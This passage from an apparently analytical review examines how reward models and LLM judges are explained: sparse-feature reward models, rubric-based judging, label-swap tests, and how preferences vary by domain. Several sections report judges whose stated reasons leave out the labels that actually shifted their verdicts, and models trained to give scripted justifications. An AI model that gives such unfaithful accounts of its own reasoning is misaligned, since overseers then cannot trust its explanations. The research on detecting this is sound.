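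The fairest comparison is probably with Skywork-Llama-8B, which scored 71.8 and whose developers also released the preference data that Zhang and colleagues used. Much of SARM's lead comes from one of the benchmark's six categories, questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 79.6 against 71.7. SARM was slightly behind on factuality and safety. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered SARM's overall score to 68.4, so the trained features do help. A more direct test of whether readability lowers the score would use the same half of the Llama model with an ordinary scoring step.

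*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse features mainly to reduce the resources needed to train reward models. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses autoencoders that other researchers have already trained for it. For each autoencoder feature, it subtracts how often the feature is active in rejected responses from how often it is active in preferred ones, then keeps the 128 features with the highest differences and the 128 with the lowest. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. SparseRM measures how far a response's activations extend along each of the 256 directions, and a small neural network turns these measurements into a score.

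Liu and colleagues trained SparseRM and several ordinary reward models on about 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. With Gemma 2 9B as the language model, SparseRM was the most accurate on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and beat most of the others on two safety datasets. They also varied the information the small network received:

| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
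| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| All the activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions did almost as well as the selected ones, so high accuracy is little evidence that the selected features are the reasons for a preference. However, when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data for a language model, the language model scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF with the reward model that used the selected directions, compared with 78.7% with the one that used all the activations.

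SparseRM is also less readable than SARM. Its scoring network can combine the 256 measurements in complicated ways, so its score doesn't split into one contribution per feature.

### Whether a feature does what its label says

SARM's breakdown gives exact numbers but inexact labels, which GPT-4o writes from examples, as GPT-5 does in Movva and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's extended version (2025) that training an autoencoder doesn't guarantee features that match the concepts people want.

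Some published labels fit their features poorly. SARM has a feature called "Ethical considerations" with a large positive weight. One of its three examples is a standard invitation to ask further questions, and another warns against requesting sensitive information by email. If the feature often responds to polite closing lines, the label overstates how much the reward model rewards ethical considerations.

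SAFER has similar problems. The feature with the largest contrast is more active in preferred responses, but GPT-4o described it as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material. SAFER counts another feature, named "harmful or unsafe content", as a sign of an unsafe response, although its description is about avoiding such content. In one of this feature's examples, the rejected response refuses to explain a move in the video game *Dark Souls* because violence isn't a positive activity. The feature may therefore respond to cautious language in general, including when the caution is misplaced.

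Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control SARM through a single feature. They chose the one most closely associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in RewardBench 2 again. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety questions and hardly changed for other responses. This supports the label because it shows the feature is active mainly where it should be. But the score is a weighted sum, so increasing a positive weight must raise the score wherever the feature is active. The test can't show which property of those responses activates the feature. It could be the refusal itself or an apology that usually comes with it.

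Research on language models that write text suggests that this distinction matters. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined features whose most typical examples were statements by a model that it is an AI. Changing the activation of such a feature made one model switch to a contemplative voice and another write as "we". They conclude that the label described when the feature was active, not what changing it would do. They also found that a model could function without any one of three features, but suppressing all three together reduced its answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text. Removing features one at a time, as Riggs and Brinkmann mostly did, could miss such effects.

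Changing one feature's activation can also disturb others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) describes such changes as "rarely clean" and tries to predict their side effects. SARM partly avoids this problem because its features go straight into the sum, and changing one feature's weight can't alter another feature's activation. In SAFER's test, the altered activations still pass through a quarter of the model's layers before they affect the score.

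Neither of these 2026 studies involved reward models, so similar failures there are likely but not established. A good check for a reward model would combine changes to its internals with rewritten responses. If a feature responds to caution, adding a warning to a response should activate it and raise the score by about as much as the feature contributes. Riggs and Brinkmann did something close to this with the thank-you features. Removing the features took away much of the score increase that the thanks had produced, but usually not all of it.

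### Needing a copy of the model

Methods that use activations require the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Developers have the weights of their own reward models, but outside auditors usually don't. Companies don't publish the weights of closed LLM judges such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so outsiders can study those judges only with methods that use responses and verdicts.

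A readable reward model such as SARM may be a good choice for a company's future training, but its features wouldn't explain the scores given by the model it replaced. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that SARM and SparseRM require retraining or a new architecture, and instead uses sparse features to reduce biases in existing reward models.

The evidence also comes from fairly small models. SAFER's reward models have at most 3 billion parameters, and the largest SARM model has about 4 billion. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test SAFER on larger models and in domains other than safety.

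## Taking the judge's own stated reasons as the explanation

Outsiders can't inspect the activations of a closed LLM judge, but they can prompt it to explain its choice. Many judge prompts already include a request for a short explanation. Some people treat these written reasons as the explanation of the verdict.

The judge's stated reasons provide a local explanation for every verdict, in any domain, without the need to fit a regression or train a sparse autoencoder. Collecting them takes little extra computation, because the judge already reads both responses and only has to write a few more sentences.

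A reader can also check many of the judge's stated reasons against the text. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3's stated reasons for rejecting one response were that it exceeded the limit and never named the product, and a reader can confirm both. But this only shows that the reasons are true of the response, which o3 could still have rejected because of its hashtags.

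### How judges come to write reasons

In the simplest version, the judge gives its verdict and then a short justification. A language model writes its output in order, so a justification written after the verdict can't have influenced the verdict.

Other prompts ask for the reasoning first. The verdict can then depend on the reasoning, because the model reads what it has already written. But the model may instead favour one response from the start and write reasoning that leads to it.

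Generative reward models write a critique of both responses and then name the better one, instead of giving a score. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning that rewards verdicts matching people's choices, regardless of what the critique contains.

A judge can also fill in a rubric, a list of criteria that a researcher writes in advance or an LLM generates for each prompt. The criteria resemble Calderon and colleagues' named concepts, except that the judge uses them to reach its verdict.

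### Rubrics that make the verdict worse

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) found that a rubric can make an LLM judge less accurate, even though it should make the judge more careful and easier to understand. The paper used BigCodeReward, a dataset in which people compared two programs written for the same request and could declare a tie. When asked for one overall judgement, the LLM Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched people's verdicts on 60.4% of 3,785 pairs. The paper also tested five rubric methods that score each response separately on each criterion and then compare the totals. These matched people's verdicts on only 48.1% to 55.0% of pairs.

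Li and colleagues blame the separate scoring. Two web pages might both satisfy a criterion such as "has a clear layout" even though anyone who saw them side by side would prefer one. When the LLM instead compared both responses directly on each criterion, the accuracy of the best rubric method rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. This change also replaced the comparison of totals with a final judgement by the LLM, so the direct comparisons may not account for the whole gain.

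The full method, CriterAlign, reached 66.3% accuracy. It splits tied criteria into finer ones and discards any criterion on which the LLM's verdict changes with the order of the responses. It also gives the LLM written guidance about where its earlier judgements differed from people's. Even without any rubric, that guidance raised the accuracy of the single overall judgement to 64.4%, so the criteria account for a fairly small part of the improvement.

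CriterAlign's final judge decides after reading both responses and the verdicts on the individual criteria. Li and colleagues prefer this to a fixed formula because a serious error should be able to outweigh several small advantages in style. That is sensible, but it means a reader can't calculate the final decision from the verdicts on the criteria, and some of those verdicts may not have affected it.

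### Changing labels that carry no evidence

The main objection to stated reasons is that a judge may write them to fit a verdict it reached in some other way. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests for this by keeping two summaries of a document fixed and changing only the labels attached to them. If the verdict or the explanation changes, something other than the summaries must have affected it.

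In most of their tests, the same LLM wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two annotators who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The experiment has five conditions:

- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** the first label attributes its summary to an LLM, and the second to a traditional program that extracts sentences from the document.
- **Flip:** the two labels change places.
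- **Placebo:** the labels look credible but carry no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the "true" ones and can revise its verdict.

Since an LLM wrote both summaries in these pairs, the "true" labels are correct only for the first one.

Tapwal and colleagues measure the verdict shift by comparing each labelled condition with the blind one. They also calculate the share of the total movement that goes towards the outcome the labels are supposed to favour, where 1 means all of it. The table shows how often each judge chose the first summary in 1,000 comparisons when it gave a verdict with a brief explanation. The last column shows how often it changed its verdict in the Reveal-After condition.

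| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo | Changed after the reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

No judge ever declared a tie, although the prompt allowed it. Without labels, the judges split their choices fairly evenly. With the "true" labels, they all moved towards the first summary, which gives every judge the maximum value of 1.

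The flipped labels suggest that the judges weren't favouring LLMs, even though this result looks that way. A judge that favoured the LLM label should have switched to the second summary when the labels were swapped, but all five still chose the first summary at least 75% of the time, and three chose it exactly as often as before. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but most of the effect didn't depend on which summary had which label.

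The reveal results are also hard to explain by favouritism. Zephyr chose the first summary every time under the flipped labels. If favouritism were the cause, telling Zephyr that an LLM had written that summary should have confirmed its choice, but it changed 82% of its verdicts. Perhaps these judges tend to change their answer when someone gives them new information and asks again.

#### Whether the explanations moved too

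Tapwal and colleagues measure the explanation shift on pairs where the verdict stayed the same as in the blind condition. They turn both explanations into embeddings and calculate the distance between them:

explanation drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The drift is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. For all five judges it was between about 0.75 and 0.81. By that definition, the cosine similarity would be about −0.5 or lower, which is hard to believe for two short texts about the same summaries. The figures may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. In either case, a judge can change its wording without changing its reasons, for example by replacing "clearer" with "easier to follow".

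A second measure scores an explanation 1 if its embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label. The average was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and at most 0.10 for the other three models. An average of 0.5 would mean no lean towards either label, so even Mistral's explanations were slightly closer to the other label on average. Tapwal and colleagues nevertheless take the higher values as a sign that the explanations lean towards the labels. Scoring explanations written without labels in the same way would give a better baseline than 0.5.

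The experiment is therefore better evidence of unstable verdicts than of invented reasons. It also covers only summaries and five small models, and its results have no confidence intervals.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure, checking whether a judge's explanation mentions the label attached to a response. They took 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative writing, and gave each response an invented label for its source, date or author. Six judges, most of them much larger than Tapwal and colleagues', chose a response from each pair and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and calculated how much this changed how often the judges chose the first response.

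GPT-4o chose a factual answer 30 percentage points more often when the answer was labeled as written in 2025 rather than 1950, but its stated reasons never mentioned the date. The same change shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices in creative writing by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. Qwen3-235B was the model most affected by labels describing authors as educated or uneducated. These labels shifted its choices in creative writing by 74 points, but only 13% of its reasons mentioned them. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier, similar study, found that judges never mentioned the labels and instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

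A reason that does mention a label isn't reliable evidence that the label affected the choice, either. Qwen3-235B mentioned labels about the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for factual answers, but swapping the labels changed its choices by only 3 points. The model may have mentioned the labels only to dismiss them.

The prompt for factual answers included an instruction to consider correctness and clarity, which probably made judges more likely to cite those qualities. The judges also wrote their reasons after giving their verdicts. None of the judges dates from 2026. Even so, anyone auditing these judges by reading their reasons would have missed most of the effect of the date labels.

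### Recording the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge collect evidence before choosing. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quoted passages that support them, and can't change the notes later. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only these notes, and the totals decide the verdict. The final justification must refer to the same notes.

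They compare this with a simpler prompt that tells the judge to consider the same four criteria but doesn't fix the evidence in advance. Since the summaries are nearly equivalent, a good judge should usually declare a tie, with or without labels. The table shows the number of ties in 1,000 comparisons.

| Judge | Criteria only, Blind | Criteria only, Truth | Evidence first, Blind | Evidence first, Truth |
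| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 840 | 215 | 937 | 925 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 804 | 198 | 924 | 920 |
| Mistral 7B | 710 | 76 | 824 | 825 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 728 | 103 | 885 | 872 |
| Zephyr 7B | 735 | 128 | 897 | 895 |

When the judges had only the criteria, they recognised most of the ties until the labels appeared, and then mostly chose the first summary. The labels made almost no difference when the evidence was recorded first. Judges using this method also changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after seeing the labels.

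The remedy also helped when Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with repetition. With it, the padding moved verdicts towards that summary by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 points under the ordinary prompt. Naming criteria alone increased the shift to 9 to 14 points, possibly because the judges counted the padding as completeness.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the remedy works mostly by producing ties. Ties were the right answer for these summaries, so a judge that always declared a tie would do even better on these measures. Tapwal and colleagues don't report how often the remedy picks the better summary when one is clearly better, so we can't tell whether it makes judges compare summaries more carefully or just declare ties more often.

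Tapwal and colleagues describe stability under irrelevant labels as necessary for reliable explanations but not sufficient. It is necessary because a judge whose verdict depends on a label has left something out if its reasons mention only the text. (A judge that openly cited the label would be giving a faithful explanation of a bad verdict.)

A stable explanation can still be wrong, as the tenant's two responses show. Suppose a judge always prefers numbered lists but always praises the winner for something else, such as its caution about local law. Changing the labels would affect neither its verdict nor its explanation, so it would pass the test with a wrong explanation. Having the judge record the evidence first might not help, since it could quote the warning accurately and still score the list higher.

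### Right verdicts with reasons that people did not give

Another way to check a judge's reasons is to compare them with the reasons people gave for the same choice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, did this with HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators explained their preferences. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the main points of each of the judge's critiques with those of the human explanation.

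Many correct verdicts came with critiques that didn't match the human ones. This happened 26.10% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% for a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters. Gemini compared its own critiques with the human ones, which may have lowered its rate. In one example, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picks the right one for its structure and calls both factually correct, while the human critique faults the other for historical errors.

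Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that such mismatches are common because a judge has only two verdicts to choose from and can easily be right by luck. In mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely, they found that correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the agreement more precisely. They used GPT-5 to split each human explanation into separate points and kept the cases with three to seven. Each judge then listed its five main reasons, and an LLM matched these one to one with the human points. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the points. o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini had similar accuracy, but the share of points o3-mini recovered was almost 50% lower. In the Tips example, both models chose the same response as the human expert. o3 recovered three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini praised the emoji and the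 formatting and recovered none.

Training a generative reward model only on its verdicts reduced this agreement, with the share of human points recovered falling from 25.1% to 21.1%. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total. Rewarding matching reasons as well as correct verdicts raised the share of human points recovered to 37.2%. The larger model's average accuracy on two benchmarks was also higher, at 84.6% compared with 80.3% after training on verdicts alone. The improvement in reasons carried over poorly to creative writing, where the share of human points recovered rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%.

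Wang, Wang and colleagues also rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. With this reward, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without it. The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its individual results don't support that figure.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which seems too strong. Two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons, and a judge that identifies a real flaw the annotator missed gets no credit for it. Agreement with human reasons also mainly measures plausibility. Training a judge to write critiques like a person's will probably make them more convincing, whether or not they drive its verdicts.

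In one of their side experiments, they rewarded the model only for matching human reasons, and it began to give verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. Rewarding reasons and verdicts together avoids this problem, but it doesn't show that the verdict would change if the reasons did.

Training can also determine the reasons a model gives for its choices. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that shared five rules, including favouring America and preferring six listed cheeses. One constitution justified the other rules by American interests, and another said they applied because the constitution assigned them. When the researchers asked the models why they had chosen a particular cheese or company, the model trained on the first constitution cited benefits to America, and the model trained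 on the second cited its constitution.

These answers could be sincere, but the constitution based on American interests included a passage on how to answer when someone asks why. The choice of justification also had little effect on how the models behaved when later training rewarded them for breaking the rules. The models chose between cheeses and companies rather than judging responses, so the comparison with LLM judges is only an analogy. Still, a judge that cites its developer's principles may be repeating what it learned to say about its choices, even if something else led to them.

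## Whether the same reasons hold in different domains

If a judge weighs the same concepts in the same way in every domain, one global explanation of its preferences is enough, and an auditor can reuse an explanation fitted on cooking questions for legal ones. Otherwise, the auditor has to collect new verdicts and fit a new explanation for each domain.

Developers often assume that the criteria should differ by domain. The judge prompt in *J-Zero* (2026), a paper on models that train themselves, has an LLM classify each question as maths, code, explanation, advice, writing or other before it chooses between two answers. The main criterion is a correct final answer for maths and usefulness in the person's situation for advice. However, such a prompt only shows what its designers want a judge to weigh.

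### What domain-specific weights add

Calderon and colleagues can test directly whether the same reasons hold in different domains, because their regression splits each concept's weight into a shared part and a deviation for each domain. They compared the full model with simpler versions on all twelve sources of preferences, including people. For the "new domain" columns below, they trained on seven domains and used only the shared weights to predict choices in the eighth. The table gives accuracy for the comparison version of the concept scores.

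| Model | People, familiar domain | People, new domain | Mean of all twelve, familiar domain | Mean of all twelve, new domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared weights plus deviations | 65.5% | 62.9% | 78.4% | 77.2% |
| Shared weights only | 62.3% | 62.3% | 77.7% | 77.0% |
| Separate weights for each domain | 63.6% | – | 77.9% | – |

In familiar domains, the deviations raise mean accuracy by only 0.7 points, and by 0.1 points in the ratings version. The gain is 3.2 points for human choices but averages 0.5 points for the LLM judges. The shared weights also work fairly well in new domains, although this test is slightly too easy because all eight domains, including the one left out of training, contributed to the list of shared concepts.

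Safety is an exception. When Calderon and colleagues left the safety data out of training, accuracy for the LLM judges fell by an average of about 6 points in the comparison version and 2 in the ratings version. In the other seven domains, accuracy in the comparison version changed by about a point at most. Accuracy for law rose slightly, so the law-specific weights were probably fitting noise.

The LLM judges were also hardest to predict on law. The comparison version predicted about 66% of their verdicts correctly on legal questions and at least 76% in every other domain. The two reward models were slightly easier to predict on law than on average, so the concepts capture something about legal answers. The LLM judges may be responding to something in those answers that the list misses.

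### Why large weights add so little accuracy

The small gains are surprising because concepts specific to one domain have some of the largest weights in Calderon and colleagues' explanations. The gains are small partly because a weight measures the effect of one unit of a concept, not how often two responses differ on it. If the responses differ on awareness of software versions in only 5% of software pairs, setting that concept's weight to zero can change at most 5% of the predictions, however large the weight is.

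Concepts also overlap. An answer that mentions the right software version will probably score well on expertise too, so a model that uses only concepts shared across domains can put more weight on expertise and lose little accuracy.

Calderon and colleagues also chose the penalties for their published charts to emphasise domain-specific effects. Even so, expertise and depth of knowledge are among the ten most heavily weighted concepts in all eight domains, both for people and for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A typical chart has one or two specialised concepts near the top, followed by concepts that recur across domains.

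But the shared weights may represent different criteria in different domains, because the LLM that scores the responses determines which concepts are relevant and what expertise means for each question. The same weight on expertise could reflect a sensible oven temperature in a recipe and knowledge of a filing deadline in a legal answer. The ablation is therefore good evidence that one set of weights can predict most LLM verdicts, but weaker evidence that judges use the same criteria in every domain.

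### Datasets with opposite preferences

Differences between datasets are much larger, and some effects change direction. Movva and colleagues picked twelve features general enough to occur in several datasets. They had GPT-5-mini label which response showed more of each feature in 10,000 pairs per dataset, then calculated the win-rate changes with length held fixed.

Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena users strongly favour an informal tone, while the preference against it is the largest effect in PRISM. Reddit users like responses that take a critical stance and emphasise harms, but Community Alignment annotators tend to reject them.

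The conflict over refusals matters most for safety. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing is associated with a 14-point drop in win rate. In Chatbot Arena, refusal has the largest effect of any feature, and users vote against it. Movva and colleagues found that in the Arena pairs where this feature was strongest, the losing response was usually an appropriate refusal. Developers often mix preference datasets, and a reward model trained on these two would receive contradictory signals about refusing.

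Some preferences hold across the datasets. People generally favour direct, on-topic responses and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, directness is associated with a 36-point rise in win rate, and writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points is associated with a 48-point drop.

### What else changes with the subject

It would be a mistake to attribute all these contradictions to subject matter. When researchers move from one "domain" to another, they often also change who chooses, who or what wrote the responses, and how a choice becomes a label:

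| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | How the winner is decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | Posts to forums on many subjects | Comments by other users | Upvotes |
| UltraFeedback | General requests | Language models | GPT-4's judgement |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever the user types | Usually two different language models | The user's vote |
| PRISM | Conversations about values | 21 language models | Annotators' rankings |
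| Community Alignment | Conversations about values | One language model told to write four diverse answers | Annotators' choices |

Annotators can differ a lot even within one dataset. Movva and colleagues estimated how strongly individual Community Alignment annotators responded to each feature. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The effect of promoting traditional, cautious choices varied with the annotator's country, and the effect of emphasising sustainability varied with both country and politics. Two datasets on the same subject could therefore show different preferences just because different people annotated them.

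Calderon and colleagues' five Reddit domains allow a cleaner comparison because in each one, people wrote the responses, other people upvoted them, and the researchers selected pairs by the same criteria. Adding domain-specific weights still improved predictions of human choices in these domains, by an average of 2.7 points in the comparison version and 2.1 in the ratings version. So the subject does seem to affect what people prefer, although forums about food and law may also attract different voters.

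The results for single domains are less reliable. For book and film recommendations, domain-specific weights added 6.4 points in the comparison version and nothing in the ratings version. Each domain has only 400 pairs for both training and testing, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

### Legal and academic advice

Wedgwood and colleagues report the largest difference between domains. They took 10,418 pairs of comments from two Reddit forums, one for legal advice and one for questions about academia, and had GPT-5.1 choose one comment from each pair. It agreed with Reddit voters on about 30% of pairs, whereas its agreement with people on the general data was roughly 70%.

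On the legal forum, voters appeared to favour automated replies that point to outside resources, which GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured. GPT-5.1 favoured detailed advice that goes beyond telling the user to contact the police more than voters did. It also preferred replies that clarify the facts or explain formal procedures over those that suggest lawsuits or surveillance technology. For each of these two features, the win-rate change differed by about 16 points between GPT-5.1 and voters. On the academic forum, voters appeared to prefer short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones.

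GPT-5.1's 30% agreement rate with the voters is hard to believe. A judge that guessed on 10,000 pairs would almost certainly end up within a point or two of 50%, and random noise in the votes would also push agreement towards 50%. If each of GPT-5.1's verdicts were reversed, agreement would be 70%.

Reddit voters may really prefer nearly the opposite of what GPT-5.1 prefers. Or the labels may be reversed, so that the comment recorded as the winner has fewer upvotes. Wedgwood and colleagues don't describe a check for this.

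Reversed labels would explain the low agreement, since correcting them would raise it to about 70%, the same as on the general data. Calderon and colleagues' legal pairs also come from Reddit, and their prompted LLM judges matched the upvotes on about 61% to 68% of them. Those pairs had to meet strict criteria, but stricter selection alone seems unlikely to more than double the agreement. Reversed labels would also explain why people seeking legal help appear to strongly prefer automated replies, which would otherwise be odd.

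Evidence from other Reddit forums supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) used questions from forums on engineering and cooking. Its judge, GPT-5-nano, agreed with volunteer annotators about as often as the volunteers agreed with each other. The study compared the judge with volunteers rather than upvotes, and used only 60 pairs per forum.

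Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour informal language, which fits what Wedgwood and colleagues report about academic advice. This agreement counts against reversed labels, but Movva and colleagues' sample covers many forums, and people who ask about academia may have different tastes.

If the labels are reversed, the voters' preferences are the opposite of the reported ones, and many of the gaps would shrink. Suppose a feature raises a reply's win rate by 8 points when GPT-5.1 judges and seems to lower it by 8 points when people vote. The reported gap is 16 points, but correcting the labels would reduce it to zero. Until someone checks the labels, these results are poor evidence that judges and people disagree more in specialist domains. The findings about GPT-5.1 alone are more reliable, because its tendency to reject replies that point the user elsewhere doesn't depend on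 the votes.

### Programming, medicine and questions with correct answers

Movva and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues both excluded non-English conversations and questions with correct answers, so their general findings cover mostly opinion and advice in English. Excluding questions with correct answers probably makes domains look more alike than they are, since correctness is likely to outweigh everything else when people or judges compare answers to a maths problem. Movva and colleagues expect their method to work in other languages, but acknowledge that some preferences may be specific to a language or culture.

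A single subject, such as programming, can contain several domains. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested the same 13 judges on three kinds of task: completing code as a developer types, answering programming questions in a chat, and editing code on request. They scored about 500 pairs per task on a list of criteria and fitted separate regressions to the developers' choices and each judge's verdicts.

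How the judges differed from developers varied by task. For completions, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code was functional and logical, and too little to whether it was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued detail specific to the developer's problem. Only six of the 16 themes that Mittal and colleagues found in the criteria appeared in all three tasks.

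These results don't show that the judges changed their reasons. Mittal and colleagues measure the gap between a judge's weight and the developers' weight, so the gap can change when developers want something different, even if the judge's weight stays the same. The pairs also come from three platforms, and a typical chat response was about 50 times as long as a typical completion. A preference for less explanation can hardly appear when the responses contain only a few lines of code. Even the best judges matched only 56% to 68% of developers' choices, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped.

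An LLM's preference can also depend on the form of the options. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, showed 13 LLMs two solutions to a programming task, first as descriptions in words and then as code. The LLMs often preferred one solution in words and the other in code. Asking an LLM judge whether it likes heavily commented code may therefore reveal little about how it will choose between two actual programs.

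In medicine, people mostly give general reasons for their preferences. Clinicians who compared responses on *MedArena* (2026) often said they chose responses for their depth and detail or their clarity, similar to the concepts Reddit users weighed. *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* reports similar reasons in a study of heart conditions. When raters preferred Gemini, the most popular model, they cited clearer explanations 35.1% of the time, more complete content 31.3%, and a better fit with clinical practice 13.7%, which is the only one of the three reasons that is particularly medical.

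This is some evidence for a common set of reasons, but it comes from what people say about their choices. A doctor might reject a response because it gives a dangerous dose and still describe the other as "clearer". *MedArena* also warns that people may prefer persuasive answers that are wrong. Neither study explains the verdicts of LLM judges on medical questions.

### Changing only the subject

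Calderon and colleagues come closest to a proper test because they used the same judges in all eight domains. But the judges compared comments by Reddit users in some domains and outputs from language models in others. A clearer test would have the same few models answer questions on many subjects, from cooking to maths, and the same judge choose between their answers under the same instructions. A study of people's preferences would need the same annotators for every subject, or at least annotators recruited the same way.

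The weights would still vary by chance. Researchers could estimate how much by splitting the cooking questions into two random halves and fitting the weights to each. If the weights for cooking and law differed no more than the weights for the two halves, they would have little reason to explain the domains separately.

Regression weights can also change merely because two concepts occur together more often in one domain than in another. Researchers should therefore make the same counterfactual rewrite in each domain, such as removing a warning from both legal answers and recipes, and check whether the judge's score changes by a similar amount.

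## How the explanations are tested, and what the tests miss

Nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a model's judgement, so researchers can't directly check whether an explanation is faithful. They test explanations indirectly instead, and a wrong explanation can pass most of the tests.

The tenant's question from the first section shows why. There, the reward model preferred response A because it was a numbered list, but someone credited its warning about local rules. That wrong explanation could do well in four of the five most common tests:

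| Test | Would the wrong explanation pass? |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting the verdict | Yes, if cautious answers are usually also lists |
| Matching a feature to its description | Yes, because response A really is more cautious |
| Changing the verdict by an edit | No, unless the edit also breaks up the list |
| Agreeing with people's reasons | Yes, if people value the warning |
| Getting a good rating from an LLM | Probably, because the reason is true of the response and sounds sensible |

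In two further tests, Calderon and colleagues have LLMs use the explanations, in one to try to write responses that a judge prefers, and in the other to decide comparisons on which the judge gave contradictory answers.

### Predicting the verdict

Calderon and colleagues treat good predictions as a minimum requirement, but a model can predict well and still explain badly.

High accuracy sometimes comes from data in which one label is much more common than the other. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) explains two LLM judges that label a single text as harmful or harmless. Its method, GloVE, condenses many local explanations into a set of rules and measures how often the rules give the same label as the judge. Without one checking step, the rules matched the judge LlamaGuard on 73% of the texts in one dataset, compared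 with 56% for the full method. But their F1 score, which measures how well the rules pick out one of the two labels, was 0, compared with 0.60 for the full method. The rules had probably labelled almost every text harmless, so they explained nothing about what LlamaGuard labels as harmful. Preference judgements mostly avoid this problem, because researchers can balance the labels by randomising which response comes first.

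Overlapping concepts are harder to deal with. Suppose a judge compares pairs of responses to legal questions, and a researcher scores each pair on four concepts. A score of 1 means the first response has more of the concept, −1 means the second does, and 0 means they are equal.

| Pair | Accuracy | Caution | Length | Formality | Judge's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | First |
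| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | First |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | First |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Second |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Second |

One researcher explains the judge's choices by accuracy and caution, and another by length and formality. If every concept has the same weight, both lists give the same sum for every pair (2, 1, 1, −1 and −2), so they predict the same winner with the same probability. More data wouldn't distinguish between the explanations if the concepts kept overlapping in this way, but editing an answer would. A researcher could rewrite an answer in informal language, keep its facts, warnings and length, and have the judge compare it with the original. The length-and-formality list predicts that the original will win, while the accuracy-and-caution list predicts no preference.

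Different lists of concepts can match the same preference data equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Findeis and colleagues are particularly worried about it in explanations of what demographic groups prefer, because someone could pick the list that fits a prejudice and truthfully claim that it matches the data. In real data, two concepts rarely overlap perfectly, but the few response pairs where they differ may then decide which concept gets the weight.

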